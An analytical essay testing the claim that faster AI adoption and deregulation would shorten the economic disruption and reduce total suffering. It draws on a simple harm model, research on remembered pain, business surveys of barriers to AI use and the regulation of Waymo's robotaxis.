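# Whether Faster AI Adoption Would Shorten the Disruption and Reduce Total Suffering

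## The argument for going faster

Artificial intelligence and robots already do some of the work people do for a living, and many forecasters expect them to take over much more. People would probably lose jobs, some towns and trades would lose most of their income, and schools, employers and governments would need years to catch up. Some people want to slow the change down. Others argue that if it is coming anyway, and people suffer for as long as it lasts, it is better to get through it quickly. They say firms should adopt AI and robots sooner and governments should remove the rules that hold them back, so that there are fewer bad years and less suffering in total.

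The argument for going faster resembles the familiar case for pulling off a sticking plaster in one go. Removing a plaster hurts only briefly at either speed, and the skin underneath has usually healed, but an economy may differ in both respects.

Here, development means making more capable AI systems, and adoption means the spread of AI and robots into work and daily life. Tawil, in a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, lists the pace of progress in capabilities, the pace of diffusion through the economy and the ability of firms and workers to adapt as separate unknowns. If all development stopped tomorrow, adoption could continue for years while firms worked out how to use the systems already on sale. Deregulation means removing, weakening, delaying or pre-empting rules that restrict the development or use of AI. Pre-emption occurs when a higher level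 of government bars a lower one from making its own rules.

Displacement is the loss of a job because a machine now does the work. The disruption period runs from the first large harms of the transition until people and institutions have adjusted. It ends when the people who lost work have found other work, or a secure income without it, which may be well after the last firm has finished automating.

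### Five premises

Spelled out, the argument has five premises.

1. The transition will happen anyway. This is false if governments, voters or sheer cost can stop it, or keep it much smaller.
2. Harm continues for as long as the transition lasts. This is false if most of the harm comes from single events, such as losing a job, whose number is the same on a fast path and a slow one.
3. Faster adoption makes the transition last less long. This is false if retraining, hiring and new institutions set the pace of recovery, and machines do not.
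4. The harm per year does not rise enough to cancel the saving. This is false if halving the length of the transition more than doubles the harm in each year of it.
5. The state at the end is better than the state now. This is false if the transition ends in lasting poverty for people without work, in a few people holding most of the power, or in catastrophe.

Premise 1, "it is coming anyway", supports going faster only if AI's arrival is fixed but its pace is open to choice. That position is coherent, but narrower than the wording suggests. In January 2026 Peter Diamandis, host of the podcast *Moonshots*, interviewed Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, and said that AI has "no velocity knob" and "no on-off switch", according to the transcript from The Singju Post (2026). If AI has no velocity knob, nobody can choose faster adoption, and advice to go faster is pointless. Musk expects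 the change because of competition, saying that companies that run entirely on AI "will demolish companies that are not". This is plausible for firms that sell in an open market. It is much less obviously true of courts, schools or hospitals, where who may do the work depends on law and public consent, and where the things that slow adoption could also keep AI out.

The argument seems to depend mostly on premises 2 and 4. Suppose ten million jobs will be lost whether adoption takes three years or ten. Faster adoption could still reduce the harm that lingers around those losses: years of not knowing whether one's trade will survive, reduced hiring of young people, pressure on wages, and angry politics. The strength of the argument depends on whether this lingering harm is greater than the harm from the losses themselves. *Too Fast to Adjust*, by the economist Eduardo Levy Yeyati, gives a reason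 to fear that it is not. In the paper's model, faster adoption squeezes the same amount of displacement into a shorter time, overwhelms a retraining system of limited size, and leaves some workers permanently outside the labour force. Those workers would gain little from an earlier end to everyone else's disruption.

Premise 5 looks like the easy one, but what it requires depends on what "faster" means. If the disruption starts on the same date and ends earlier, people trade years of disruption for years of the end state, which only has to be better than the disruption. But deregulation might also bring the starting date forward. People would then lose some years of the present too, and the end state would have to be better than the present to make up for them. Musk's forecast would easily meet that test. *Elon Musk says saving for retirement is irrelevant* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports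 that he expects AI and robots to bring more than people could think of as abundance, with an income that buys everyone whatever they want. Musk himself questioned, though, whether people would actually want a future in which "your job won't matter."

None of the five premises is about deregulation. Moving from "adopt faster" to "remove the rules" requires the further claim that rules hold adoption back more than cost, habit or distrust do.

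### Two other arguments for speed

People often run the shorter-pain argument together with two others that lead to the same policies.

The benefits-sooner argument is that if AI raises productivity, a country that spreads it earlier grows richer earlier. In the humanitarian version, every year of delay leaves people ill or dying whom better technology might have saved. The race argument is that whichever country or company moves first will have the wealth, the weapons or the influence, so each has to move faster than its rivals.

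The three arguments depend on different facts. If the transition caused no pain, the shorter-pain argument would no longer apply, but the benefits-sooner argument would be just as strong. If every rival stopped work, only the race argument would fail. If speed turned out to increase total suffering, the shorter-pain argument would be wrong, but someone persuaded by the growth or race argument could still consider the extra suffering worthwhile. The claim that a fast transition hurts less therefore needs evidence about the people who go through it. Evidence that AI raises output, or that China is close behind, does very little to support it.

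### What advocates of speed have said

Many people in industry and politics want AI to go faster, but it is surprisingly hard to find any who explicitly say that speed would shorten the painful period.

Mamut (2025), who heads a company that sells software for managing AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own), makes one of the clearest arguments for speed in *AI will take your job. Get over it*. She argues that Russian society resisted the change from communism to capitalism in the 1990s, and that as a result millions of people who had relied on state jobs were lost in the new economy, life expectancy plummeted, and the country ended the decade by electing an authoritarian. With AI, she writes, "we have the opportunity to avoid suffering by proactively embracing change", and she says the change has to come faster than people think possible.

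Mamut does tie speed to less suffering, but she wants to speed up personal adaptation. She advises people to pay for AI tools, train their intuition and move towards work that depends on human presence, and she does not ask for deregulation. Workers who adapt faster would shorten the disruption at any given pace of adoption, and someone who wants adoption to slow down could take all of her advice. Her example is also contested, since many critics of Russia's "shock therapy" blame the haste of the reforms for the same suffering.

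Ben Goertzel, a researcher who helped to establish the study of artificial general intelligence (AGI, a machine with the general abilities of a human being), holds a similar view for different reasons. In *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, a debate with Shapira, he said that accelerating "the right sort of AGI development" would "decrease not only short-term suffering but decrease existential risk", the risk of human extinction or something equally final. He thinks both dangers are worst in the period between the first human-level AGI and superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), but he does not want to rush through it. He said that an AGI will not upgrade itself at the maximum possible speed if its makers do their job right, and that he does not want rival governments to force the pace.

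Shapira then asked Goertzel whether he would turn up an imaginary dial that halved the time to every research breakthrough. Goertzel said he would, because he expects his own group to reach AGI before the large companies and the Chinese government, and thinks it would still do so if everyone doubled their speed. In an earlier interview with Koetsier, *AGI in 3 to 8 years*, he was more worried about the path to AGI than about life afterwards, particularly for the developing world. He called eight or ten years "a blip on the historical timeframe" but said it was longer than his two small children had been alive. He therefore takes the length of the transition seriously, but his case for speed rests mainly on who builds AGI and what it could do.

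Politicians give different reasons for going faster. The Irish Times' *Why do politicians want AI to go faster?*, a 2026 column, collects several of their remarks. Rachel Reeves, the British chancellor of the exchequer, wants the country to "achieve the fastest rate of AI adoption" in the G7 group of rich democracies. The column traces the appeal to growth, since a government with a moribund economy would like the productivity gains early. Reeves admitted in the same speech that there would be "bumps in the road", and the columnist objects that bumps ahead are not usually a reason to accelerate. Reeves, as quoted, did not argue that faster adoption would get the country through the disruption sooner, as a believer in the shorter-pain argument might. Faster adoption would also make each disruption more severe, as premise 4 covers.

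Donald Trump talks about a "race", and his administration put the word in the title of its July 2025 AI plan, *Winning the Race*. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said adoption "does feel surprisingly slow" considering what is possible, but his remark doesn't address how long people's hardship would last. The Irish Times notes that technology leaders have something to sell. One of them, Dario Amodei of the AI company Anthropic, expects "unusually painful" disruption, partly because people will find it hard to adapt to the pace.

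In Khosla Ventures' *AI*, the investor Vinod Khosla argues against slowing development with regulation because of competition with China: "Falling behind is by far the largest danger that scares me." He grants that the transition "may be painful in the short term for those displaced", and proposes easing that pain through policy, including redistribution paid for by faster growth.

In Moonshots with Peter Diamandis' *Elon Musk on AGI Timeline* (2026), Diamandis said that his concern was not the long run but "the next three to seven years". Musk agreed: "The transition will be bumpy." The accompanying summary wrongly attributes the figure to Musk, saying he predicted massive disruption to white-collar work within three to seven years. Musk did predict radical change, social unrest and immense prosperity all at once. He then said he wanted AI and robots because of the American national debt,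 which he thinks will bankrupt the country without them. Neither man connected a faster transition with a gentler or shorter one in that exchange.

The forecast that best suits this argument comes from Mo Gawdat, a former Google executive. In an interview that The Singju Post (2025) transcribed, he expects 12 to 15 years of dystopia, with a clear slide from 2027, followed by something like utopia once humans hand over completely to AI. One could infer that an earlier handover would end the dystopia sooner. But the forecast alone doesn't justify hurrying. Gawdat also blames the dystopia on human values, which he expects AI to magnify while humans are still in charge. If he is right, spreading AI faster among those same humans could make the years before the handover worse.

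Politicians may avoid the shorter-pain argument in speeches out of simple prudence, because they would have to tell voters that hard years are coming and then ask to have them sooner. The argument is still worth testing because it is the only one of the three based on reducing the suffering that people fear from the transition. The other two, growth and victory, are reasons to put up with that suffering.

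### Marx on birth-pangs and free trade

The hope of hurrying through a painful transition is much older than AI. In the preface to *Capital* (1867), Karl Marx wrote that a society can neither leap over the phases of its development nor abolish them by law, but that it "can shorten and lessen the birth-pangs". People who argue for faster AI adoption likewise assume that the transition is certain but the amount of pain can change. Marx, however, listed shortening and lessening separately, whereas they expect a shorter transition to be less painful. He was also thinking of regulation rather than deregulation. Just before that sentence, he explains why the book gives so much space to the English factory laws that limited working hours and child labour, and he says that other nations should learn from England.

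A speech on free trade that Marx gave in Brussels in January 1848 is closer to a real call for acceleration. Most of it describes how free trade would hurt workers, chiefly by driving wages down towards the bare minimum. Marx supported free trade anyway, because "the free trade system hastens the social revolution". On this reasoning, the hardship brings the revolution sooner by sharpening the conflict between the classes until the old order breaks. Britain kept to free trade for most of the next eighty years, and the revolution did not come. Anyone who applies the same reasoning to AI has to accept that each year of disruption will hurt more, and be confident that the disruption will end sooner.

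## How total suffering depends on intensity and duration

Total suffering is the intensity of each person's suffering, added up over time and across everyone affected. One person who suffers at an intensity of 2 for three years adds 6 units to the total, and so do three people who suffer at that intensity for one year each. Halving the length of a transition therefore halves the total only if the intensity and the number of people suffering stay the same, and a faster transition could change both.

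### A simple model

Suppose that D people lose their jobs to machines at an even pace over T years, so that D/T people lose them each year. Each year of the transition then does two kinds of harm. One is a fixed cost, F, for the lingering harm, such as worry and pressure on wages, that goes on for as long as the transition does. The other comes from the job losses themselves and equals c(D/T)^a. Here c sets the scale of the harm, and the exponent a sets how steeply it rises as the losses come faster. Over T years the total harm, H, is:

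`H = T × [F + c(D/T)^a] = F·T + c·D^a·T^(1−a)`

If a is exactly 1, twice as many job losses in a year do exactly twice the harm. The second term is then c·D, whether the transition takes one year or twenty. Only F·T changes with the length, so the shortest transition is best. If a is below 1, the case for speed is stronger, because each loss does less harm when many happen at once. This could happen because unemployment may carry less shame when many neighbors are also out of work, and because a sudden crisis can push a government to fund help that it would not fund in a slow decline.

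If a is above 1, the harm is convex, meaning that it more than doubles when the rate of change doubles. Retraining systems have limited room, which is the source of the problem in *Too Fast to Adjust*; people who lose a job in a bad labour market tend to lose more earnings; and when all the large employers in a town cut staff together, the shops that served those workers suffer too. A shorter transition now reduces F·T but increases the harm from job losses. The total is lowest where the two effects balance. To find that point, set the slope of H, which is F − (a−1)c·D^a·T^(−a), to zero and solve for T:

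`T* = D[(a−1)c/F]^(1/a)`

This example uses 30 million job losses (D = 30, in millions), with c = 1, F = 9 and a = 2. These numbers are illustrative. Nobody has measured F or c, and the unit of harm is arbitrary. In the last column, F is 36 instead of 9.

| Length of transition | Job losses a year | Harm from job losses | Total harm if F = 9 | Total harm if F = 36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 years | 12 million | 360 | 382.5 | 450 |
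| 5 years | 6 million | 180 | 225 | 360 |
| 10 years | 3 million | 90 | 180 | 450 |
| 20 years | 1.5 million | 45 | 225 | 765 |

When F is 9, a ten-year transition minimizes total suffering, at 180 units. Five-year and 20-year transitions both total 225, the first because it causes more harm from job losses and the second because it has more years of general misery. Going faster would therefore reduce total suffering in a country on the 20-year path but increase it in an otherwise identical country on the ten-year path.

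Premise 4 of the argument for speed, that yearly harm less than doubles, is true for the first country, where going from 20 years to ten raises it from 11.25 units to 18. The premise is false for the second country, where going from ten years to five raises yearly harm from 18 units to 45. The yearly harm from job losses quadruples in both countries, but in the first it starts as a small part of the yearly harm, so its growth matters less.

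Raising F to 36 brings the best length down to five years. An advocate of speed could therefore accept that fast displacement is disproportionately harmful and still make the case for a faster transition, by showing that the years of waiting and worrying are bad enough. F might easily be large, because tens of millions of people who will never lose their jobs may spend the transition afraid that they will, and even a little fear in each of them would add up to a large total.

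The exponent matters just as much. Suppose that job losses do 9 units of harm a year on the ten-year path, whatever the exponent, and that F is again 9. The best length is then 12.6 years if a is 3, 6.3 years if a is 1.5, and 2.6 years if a is 1.2. To show that adoption should slow down, a critic therefore has to show that harm is strongly convex, or that the present path is already shorter than the best one, because convexity alone is not enough.

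Small mistakes about the pace add little suffering in this model. With F at 9 and a at 2, an eight-year transition comes to 184.5 units, only 2.5% more than a ten-year one. The total is much higher at extreme paces, such as a two-year transition, which comes to 468 units.

The model is crude. It assumes that F is the same at every speed, but people probably worry more when change is faster. If so, some of F belongs in the convex term and the best transition length is longer. The model also assumes that the general misery stops on the day the last job is lost. If the misery instead lasts for years afterwards regardless of speed, F·T overstates how much of it a faster transition prevents.

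### Job losses that a slower pace avoids

The formula treats D as fixed, but the speed of adoption can change it too. People leave every occupation each year to retire, look after relatives or do something else, and an employer who wants a smaller staff can choose not to replace them. If 3% of an occupation's workers leave each year and nobody hires, the occupation shrinks by 30% in about 12 years without any layoffs, because 0.97^12 is roughly 0.69.

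To make the same cut in four years, employers have to shrink the occupation by about 8.5% a year. Ordinary departures account for 3 percentage points of that, and layoffs for the other 5.5. In an occupation of 100,000 people, about 19,500 of the 30,000 lost jobs would be cut through layoffs.

Speed then has a drawback even if a is 1, when the shortest transition would be best by the formula alone. Shortening the transition from 12 years to four saves eight years of F but adds 19,500 layoffs. The effect levels off because layoffs cannot exceed the 30,000 posts that disappear. Going from four years to two would add only about 5,000. Someone who already expects a very fast transition should therefore worry less about the layoffs added by making it faster.

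Real turnover is higher than 3%, at least in the United States. *What's behind occupational separations?* (2019), by Andrew O'Bar of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, gives the Bureau's projections that each year from 2016 to 2026, 4.7% of workers would leave the labour force and 6.4% would switch occupation. Departures from the labour force alone would shrink an average occupation by 30% in a little over seven years. With occupation switches included, the same reduction would take three years, so even the four-year path would need no layoffs.

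The larger figure is probably too optimistic for AI, because people can switch occupation only if another occupation is hiring, and AI could shrink many kinds of office work at once. The average also hides large differences by age, the strongest influence on who leaves. In O'Bar's example, a woman with a degree in a healthcare occupation has a 1.1% chance of leaving the labour force in a given year in her early forties and a 5.4% chance in her early sixties. An occupation can therefore shrink quickly with little disruption only if many of its workers are near retirement.

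Official forecasts put the actual pace far below any of these limits. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026) projects that office and administrative support, the fastest-shrinking of 22 large occupational groups, will lose 4.0% of its jobs (752,100) between 2025 and 2035. That is only about 0.4% a year, so natural turnover could cover the whole decline, although particular jobs within the group may shrink faster. These projections assume that technology will progress about as fast as it has in the past. The Bureau warns that its methods are unlikely to give reasonable results if technology advances much more rapidly, and the state of AI in late 2026 is a good reason to take that warning seriously.

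So far, many employers seem to be adjusting to AI by hiring less. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), based on interviews at 58 companies that use its AI model, Claude, reports few layoffs but reduced hiring. *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan* (Neely, 2026) reports that two-thirds of the companies said they were hiring less because of AI, while only two described someone losing a job because the company had eliminated the position. About a third of the reductions came from not replacing people who resigned. Most of the rest came from companies that expected to grow without adding the staff they would once have needed. Ten companies hired more, mainly to introduce the tools. Anthropic was interviewing its own customers, and managers may find it easier to discuss reduced hiring than layoffs. Still, *What is really happening to jobs?*, a 2026 brief from the Stanford Institute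 for Economic Policy Research, finds a similar pattern in what human resources executives say.

Cutting posts by not replacing people who leave still harms the young people who would have filled them. On the 12-year path, all 30,000 lost posts are missed openings. On the four-year path, about 10,500 are missed openings and the other 19,500 are jobs that somebody held. A missed opening is probably the lesser harm in most cases, since a person of 22 can choose another trade more easily than a person of 50 can leave one. But a 12-year hiring freeze closes the trade to 12 successive years of school-leavers and graduates. The formula counts their harm in F, not as displacement, so a slow path removes some harm from the second term and puts part of it back in the first.

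### Whether suffering can be added up

The formula adds one person's worry to another person's lost career as if both could be measured in the same units. The philosopher Jeremy Bentham proposed sums of this kind in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789). He wrote that how much a pain counts for one person depends on its intensity, duration, certainty and nearness, and that for a community it also depends on the pain's "extent", the number of people it affects. He told legislators to add up the pleasures and pains for each person and then for everyone together, though he did not expect them to do this before every decision.

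The economist Francis Edgeworth gave the sum its mathematical form in *Mathematical Psychics* (1881), where he measured happiness in "intensity-time-number units". He imagined a perfect instrument, the hedonimeter, that would record a person's pleasure from moment to moment as a curve. The area under the curve between two dates would be the quantity of happiness in that period. H is the same kind of area for pain, added up across many people.

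Edgeworth thought a census could count people and a clock could measure time, but he found "peculiar difficulties" in measuring intensity. His unit was the smallest difference in pleasure that a person can notice, and he called the equality of all such units "a first principle incapable of proof". Choosing F and c raises the same difficulty. Statisticians can count job losses and years, but they have no agreed way to say how many anxious years are as bad as one lost career, and the best length of the transition depends on that ratio.

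Adding up suffering over time is easier to defend within one life. The psychologists Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993) ask us to imagine a series of painful daily injections. If the difference between nine injections and seven is the pain of two injections, then the suffering adds up. The example works best if every injection hurts equally. Months without work probably do not all hurt equally, since suffering may intensify as savings run out and employers grow wary.

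The length of the transition also differs from the length of any one person's suffering. A clerk might lose her job in the seventh year of a ten-year transition and be out of work for eight months. Completing the transition in five years would not cut her unemployment to four months, and could extend it to two years if more people were competing for each vacancy. The comparison with pulling off a sticking plaster fails here because the same person feels the plaster come off whether it is pulled quickly or slowly, while different people lose their jobs at different points in a transition.

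### How people remember pain

People's judgements of past pain do not follow Edgeworth's sum. In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993) had 32 male students hold one hand in painfully cold water, at 14 °C, for 60 seconds. In another trial, each student held the other hand in 14 °C water for 60 seconds and then kept it there for 30 more while the water warmed to about 15 °C, which most still found unpleasant. Half the students did the long trial first. When asked which trial they would rather repeat, 22 of the 32 chose the long one, although it contained all the pain of the short one and an extra 30 seconds.

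The preference came mainly from students who had felt the pain ease. Of the 21 who reported a clear drop in discomfort at the end, 17 chose the long trial, while the other 11 students split almost evenly. Most students knew which trial had lasted longer, but this had little influence on their choice. In a repeat of the experiment without moment-by-moment ratings, 24 of 37 chose the long trial.

Kahneman and colleagues explain the choice by two habits of memory. People judge a painful episode largely by its worst and last moments (the peak-end rule), and they give little weight to how long it lasted (duration neglect). Earlier experiments had also found duration neglect. When people watched short films, some of them very unpleasant, tripling a film's length did not reliably change their overall rating. In another study, patients rated their discomfort every minute during a colonoscopy (an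 examination of the bowel) and judged the whole procedure afterwards. The procedures lasted between 4 and 69 minutes, but their length had no significant effect on the overall judgements.

If remembered suffering is what matters, these results favour a slower transition with a gentle end. A fast transition has a higher peak, and being short does little to improve how people remember it. But Kahneman and colleagues regard their students' choice as a mistake. They doubt that anyone who had kept a hand in the cold water for a minute would have refused a dry towel and chosen another half-minute instead. If lived suffering is what matters, the total is still intensity added up over time, and the experiments suggest that memory is a bad way to estimate it.

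Advocates of speed can use that second reading to argue that people who recall a sudden wave of factory closures as worse than 30 years of slow decline may be neglecting duration, as the students did. Voters and historians could make the same mistake about AI and underrate the harm of a long, undramatic transition.

Neither side should rely heavily on experiments that lasted minutes, though, because the peak-end rule seems to weaken as time passes after an episode. *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* cites evidence that peaks and ends lose their influence on memory somewhere between three and seven weeks after an event, when people rely more on general knowledge of it. It also cites surveys in three countries in which the time-weighted average of people's feelings over a whole day best predicted how they judged it, while the end of the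 day hardly mattered. People looking back on a decade of disruption may well take its length into account.

### Extreme suffering

Some philosophers reject adding up suffering when some of it is extreme. They hold that one person's agony is worse than any amount of mild suffering, however many people share it. Many people likewise feel that it would be wrong to torture one person to spare a billion others a slight headache.

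The main objection to this view proceeds by small steps. Two years of pain very slightly less intense than agony seem worse than one year of agony. If the time keeps doubling and the pain keeps easing slightly, the result is eventually many centuries of mild discomfort, and if every comparison along the way is right, those centuries are worse than the year of agony. Anyone who denies this has to claim either that at some step a barely noticeable easing of pain outweighs any amount of extra time, or that "worse than" does not always carry over from one step to the next, and both claims are hard to accept.

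The strict view removes most of F from the model, because general worry and lower wages are mostly mild. If job losses cause nearly all the extreme suffering, for instance through destitution or suicide, and if that harm is convex, then the best length for the disruption grows without limit as F approaches zero, so in the limit slower adoption would always be better.

A milder version still adds up everyone's suffering but gives more weight to intense suffering. Suppose the 9 units of F come from 90 million people worrying at an intensity of 0.1 each, and the 9 units from job losses on the ten-year path come from 3 million people suffering at an intensity of 3. If each person's intensity is squared before adding, the worry counts for only 0.9 a year and the job losses for 27. If the extra harm from faster displacement comes from more intense suffering per person, the best length rises from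 ten years to about 39.

Giving extra weight to extreme suffering does not always favour slower adoption. A long transition can also cause extreme suffering, since years of hopelessness in a declining town can end in addiction or suicide. Some people are already in agony from diseases that better technology might cure, and a longer transition could make them wait longer for treatment. On either version of the view, their pain outweighs a great deal of ordinary disruption.

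## Whether deregulation speeds up adoption

Deregulation can shorten the transition only if rules are slowing adoption. A robotaxi company cannot carry passengers without a permit. But no rule is stopping an accountancy firm that just hasn't got round to trying AI, so repealing an AI law might not change what it does. Surveys of businesses suggest that most firms are more like the accountancy firm than the robotaxi company.

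### Why firms say they do not use AI

The largest of these surveys is the US Census Bureau's, which has a sample of about 1.2 million businesses. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 117,000 of them, roughly 10%, answered a set of questions on AI between November 2025 and February 2026, and that 18% of firms used AI in at least one part of the business. According to the NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*, 56% of firms did not plan to use it in the next six months.

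*Data Show Limited AI Adoption Among North Carolina Businesses* (Smith) reports why some firms in the state, where AI use closely tracks the national average, have no plans to use AI. Of these firms, 63% said AI did not apply to their business, 22% cited privacy and security, and 7% cited cost. Among the reasons Smith lists, only privacy and security has an obvious link to regulation.

Legal worries are more common in the OECD's *Generative AI and the SME Workforce*, which is based on a late-2024 survey of more than 5,000 small and medium-sized firms in seven countries. *Why companies that considered AI decided against it*, by the AI Council at BCCI, analyses figures from Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, in which these worries are also common. *Adoption and investment in AI across the euro area*, by Ferrando, Lamboglia and colleagues, uses a survey of about 6,000 firms in 12 countries.

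| Survey | Firms that gave reasons | See no use for AI | Lack skills or knowledge | Legal or privacy worries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Census Bureau (North Carolina), 2025–26 | No plans to use AI | 63% | 22% knowledge, 6% skilled workers | 22% |
| OECD, late 2024 | Do not use generative AI | 57% | 50% | 54% legal, 52% data |
| Eurostat, 2025 | Considered AI but do not use it | 18% | 70% | 54% legal, 53% data protection |
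| Euro area, December 2025 | Use AI moderately, rarely or never | 16% | 25% | 19% |

The figures differ so much partly because the surveys asked different groups of firms. Eurostat's group excludes firms that never considered AI because they never saw a use for it. The euro area shares for all the barriers add up to about 100%, so each firm apparently named only one main barrier, which makes the shares lower. *Adopting and investing in AI* (Ferrando, Lamboglia and colleagues, 2026) reports that 30% of euro area firms that do not use AI at all see no use for it.

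Eurostat's figure of 54% for legal uncertainty supports deregulation less strongly than it appears to, because it covers few firms. Only 11% of EU firms with ten or more workers had considered AI without using it, and the 54% of them that were worried about the law make up about 6% of all such firms. If they all began using AI, the share of firms using it would rise from 20% to 26%. The real gain would probably be smaller, because many of these firms also lack anyone who knows how to use AI.

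Rules could still have effects that this calculation leaves out. Talk of strict laws may have stopped some firms from considering AI, and firms that already use it may keep it away from sensitive work. In the euro area survey, 23% of large firms named data, privacy and ethics as a barrier, against 16% of smaller ones, and the share was highest, at 26%, in information technology and research. These firms know AI best, so regulation probably affects how deeply they use it more than whether they start.

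Firms under the same rules also differ widely in how much they use AI. According to the AI Council at BCCI, 55% of EU firms with at least 250 workers use AI, compared with 17% of those with 10 to 49. In Romania, under the same EU laws, only 5% of firms use it. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that use in May 2026 was 34% in finance and insurance and about 14% in retail, although banks and insurers face far more regulation than shops do. Regulation has not kept finance from being one of the leading users, but the comparison does not show that its rules are harmless, because finance also involves more of the paperwork that AI is good at.

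Among countries, too, lighter regulation doesn't always go with higher adoption. In the OECD survey, Germany had the highest use of generative AI, at 39% of small and medium-sized firms, and Japan had the lowest, at 24%. The EU's AI Act was already law in Germany, while Japan had no general AI law. Such comparisons are most reliable within a single survey, because estimates depend heavily on how adoption is defined. The Federal Reserve (2026) lists American estimates for late 2025 that range from 18% of firms to 78% of employment.

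All this evidence is indirect. A proper test would follow similar firms before and after only some of them gained an exemption, and none of these surveys does that.

### Brakes that repeal leaves in place

AI tools themselves are cheap for most firms. Only 9% of euro area firms said the cost exceeded the benefit. The expense comes from running the tools and learning to use them. *Empowering SMEs in the age of AI* (Bianchini, Lasheras Sancho and Larraín Aylwin, 2026) surveyed 2,018 small and medium-sized firms in 12 countries about digital tools in general. Of these firms, 39% named maintenance costs as a problem and 38% named a lack of time for training. The firms were customers of online platforms, so they do not represent small business as a whole and were probably more at ease with technology than most.

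Missing skills are the most common complaint in both European surveys, and the complaint persists as adoption spreads. Markeviciute (2026) notes in *Why European businesses are not using AI tools* that medium-sized firms in Denmark and Finland are among the most likely in the EU to cite a lack of expertise, although both countries usually lead in AI use. Firms may notice what they lack only once they try to use AI. If so, a long list of complaints can be a sign that adoption is under way, and addressing the most common one may not speed up adoption much.

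Reorganising work is harder still. About 70% of euro area firms use AI to some extent, but only 7% describe their use as significant. In the United States, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* finds that 57% of firms using AI confine it to three or fewer business functions, and that most users have not changed their operations to support it. Incompatible systems are the main barrier for 19% of euro area firms, rising to 23% in the countries where AI is most widespread. Repealing an AI law would not fix this problem for a firm that runs its orders through a 20-year-old database.

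Distrust of AI's output is the main barrier for 13% of euro area firms and for 23% in information technology and research. This distrust is partly a judgement about reliability, since much of the saving disappears if an employee has to check everything an AI system writes. The higher figure in information technology and research suggests that familiarity with the technology does not always remove the distrust.

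Repealing AI regulations would also leave most liability in place, because most of it comes from ordinary law. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares, and it did not need an AI statute to do so. To remove this risk, a government would have to shield firms from claims by their own customers, which is a much bigger step than reducing regulatory requirements.

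Knowing what competitors are doing does seem to encourage adoption. About 80% of euro area firms underestimate how many of their competitors are investing in AI, by 18 percentage points on average. In a randomised trial that Ferrando and colleagues describe, researchers gave some firms the true figures for their competitors, and those firms raised their own planned rate of AI investment by nearly 2 percentage points. The trial measured plans rather than actual investment, but it is better evidence of cause and effect than the surveys of barriers. It tested the effect of information, not deregulation.

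### Where permission decides the pace

In most office work, nobody needs permission to use AI. American workers often start using it before their employers do. 22.6% of businesses say their employees use AI for work tasks, while 17.9% say the business itself uses it.

In the United States, a company generally needs authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration to sell software that diagnoses disease from scans. Faster approval would bring such products to market earlier, but hospitals would still have to buy them, connect them to patient records and persuade doctors to rely on them.

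Professional licensing allows a good deal of AI adoption while protecting the jobs of license holders. A law firm can have AI draft a contract today, but in most places only a lawyer may represent a client in court, and a doctor has to sign most prescriptions. Abolishing these rules would speed up displacement more than it would speed up adoption, so anyone hoping for a gentler transition should consider the two separately.

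### Waymo

Driverless cars are a clear example of a technology whose adoption depends on regulatory approval. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in October 2020, when Arizona required little in advance. California's regulator did not allow it to offer paid driverless rides across San Francisco at all hours until August 2023. San Francisco's harder streets and Waymo's later start there explain some of the gap of almost three years, but it is reasonable to think that Arizona's lighter rules brought the service forward.

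By November 2026 Waymo was operating in 15 American cities, and Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reported that the company was providing more than half a million rides a week. Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, up to June 2026, found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

California banned Waymo from its freeways on 11 November 2026. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) describes the two incidents behind the decision. Three of the company's cars drove into an active construction closure on Highway 101, and another tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic on Highway 280. Waymo said the construction incident caused no collisions or injuries. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles cited "recurring incursions"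 into construction zones despite earlier corrective action. The ban will remain until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026).

Advocates of deregulation can fairly ask why a state would restrict cars that seem to hurt far fewer people than human drivers do. If the 82% figure held on freeways, every trip that went back to a human driver would add risk. But the figure is an average, and most of the miles behind it were probably on city streets, since Waymo offered freeway rides in only five areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). It provides little evidence about what happens when a car going at freeway speed enters a closed lane where a road crew is working.

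The pace also depended on Waymo's own decisions, since a company with a reputation to protect may slow down without an order. Waymo stopped its freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where California has no authority, and said it wanted to evaluate its performance. This was its second halt to freeway rides in 2026, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Waymo's cars kept running on city streets during the halt.

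### When rules help adoption

Waymo had good reason to be careful. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors company. The robotaxi dragged her about six metres. California suspended Cruise's permits that month, saying the company had misrepresented the safety of its cars. Cruise then stopped driverless operations nationwide, and General Motors gave up funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. Rules that catch a dangerous fault early could therefore speed up adoption over ten years even if they slow it in the first two. Such rules also benefit the companies that stay in business, since a passenger frightened by one company's accident may avoid every company's cars.

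Clear liability rules can also encourage adoption. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes a company responsible for how an authorised self-driving car behaves, and protects the person in the driving seat from prosecution for how the car drives itself. Few people would buy a self-driving car if they could go to prison for its mistakes. This added regulation should therefore increase adoption, though that has not yet been shown in Britain.

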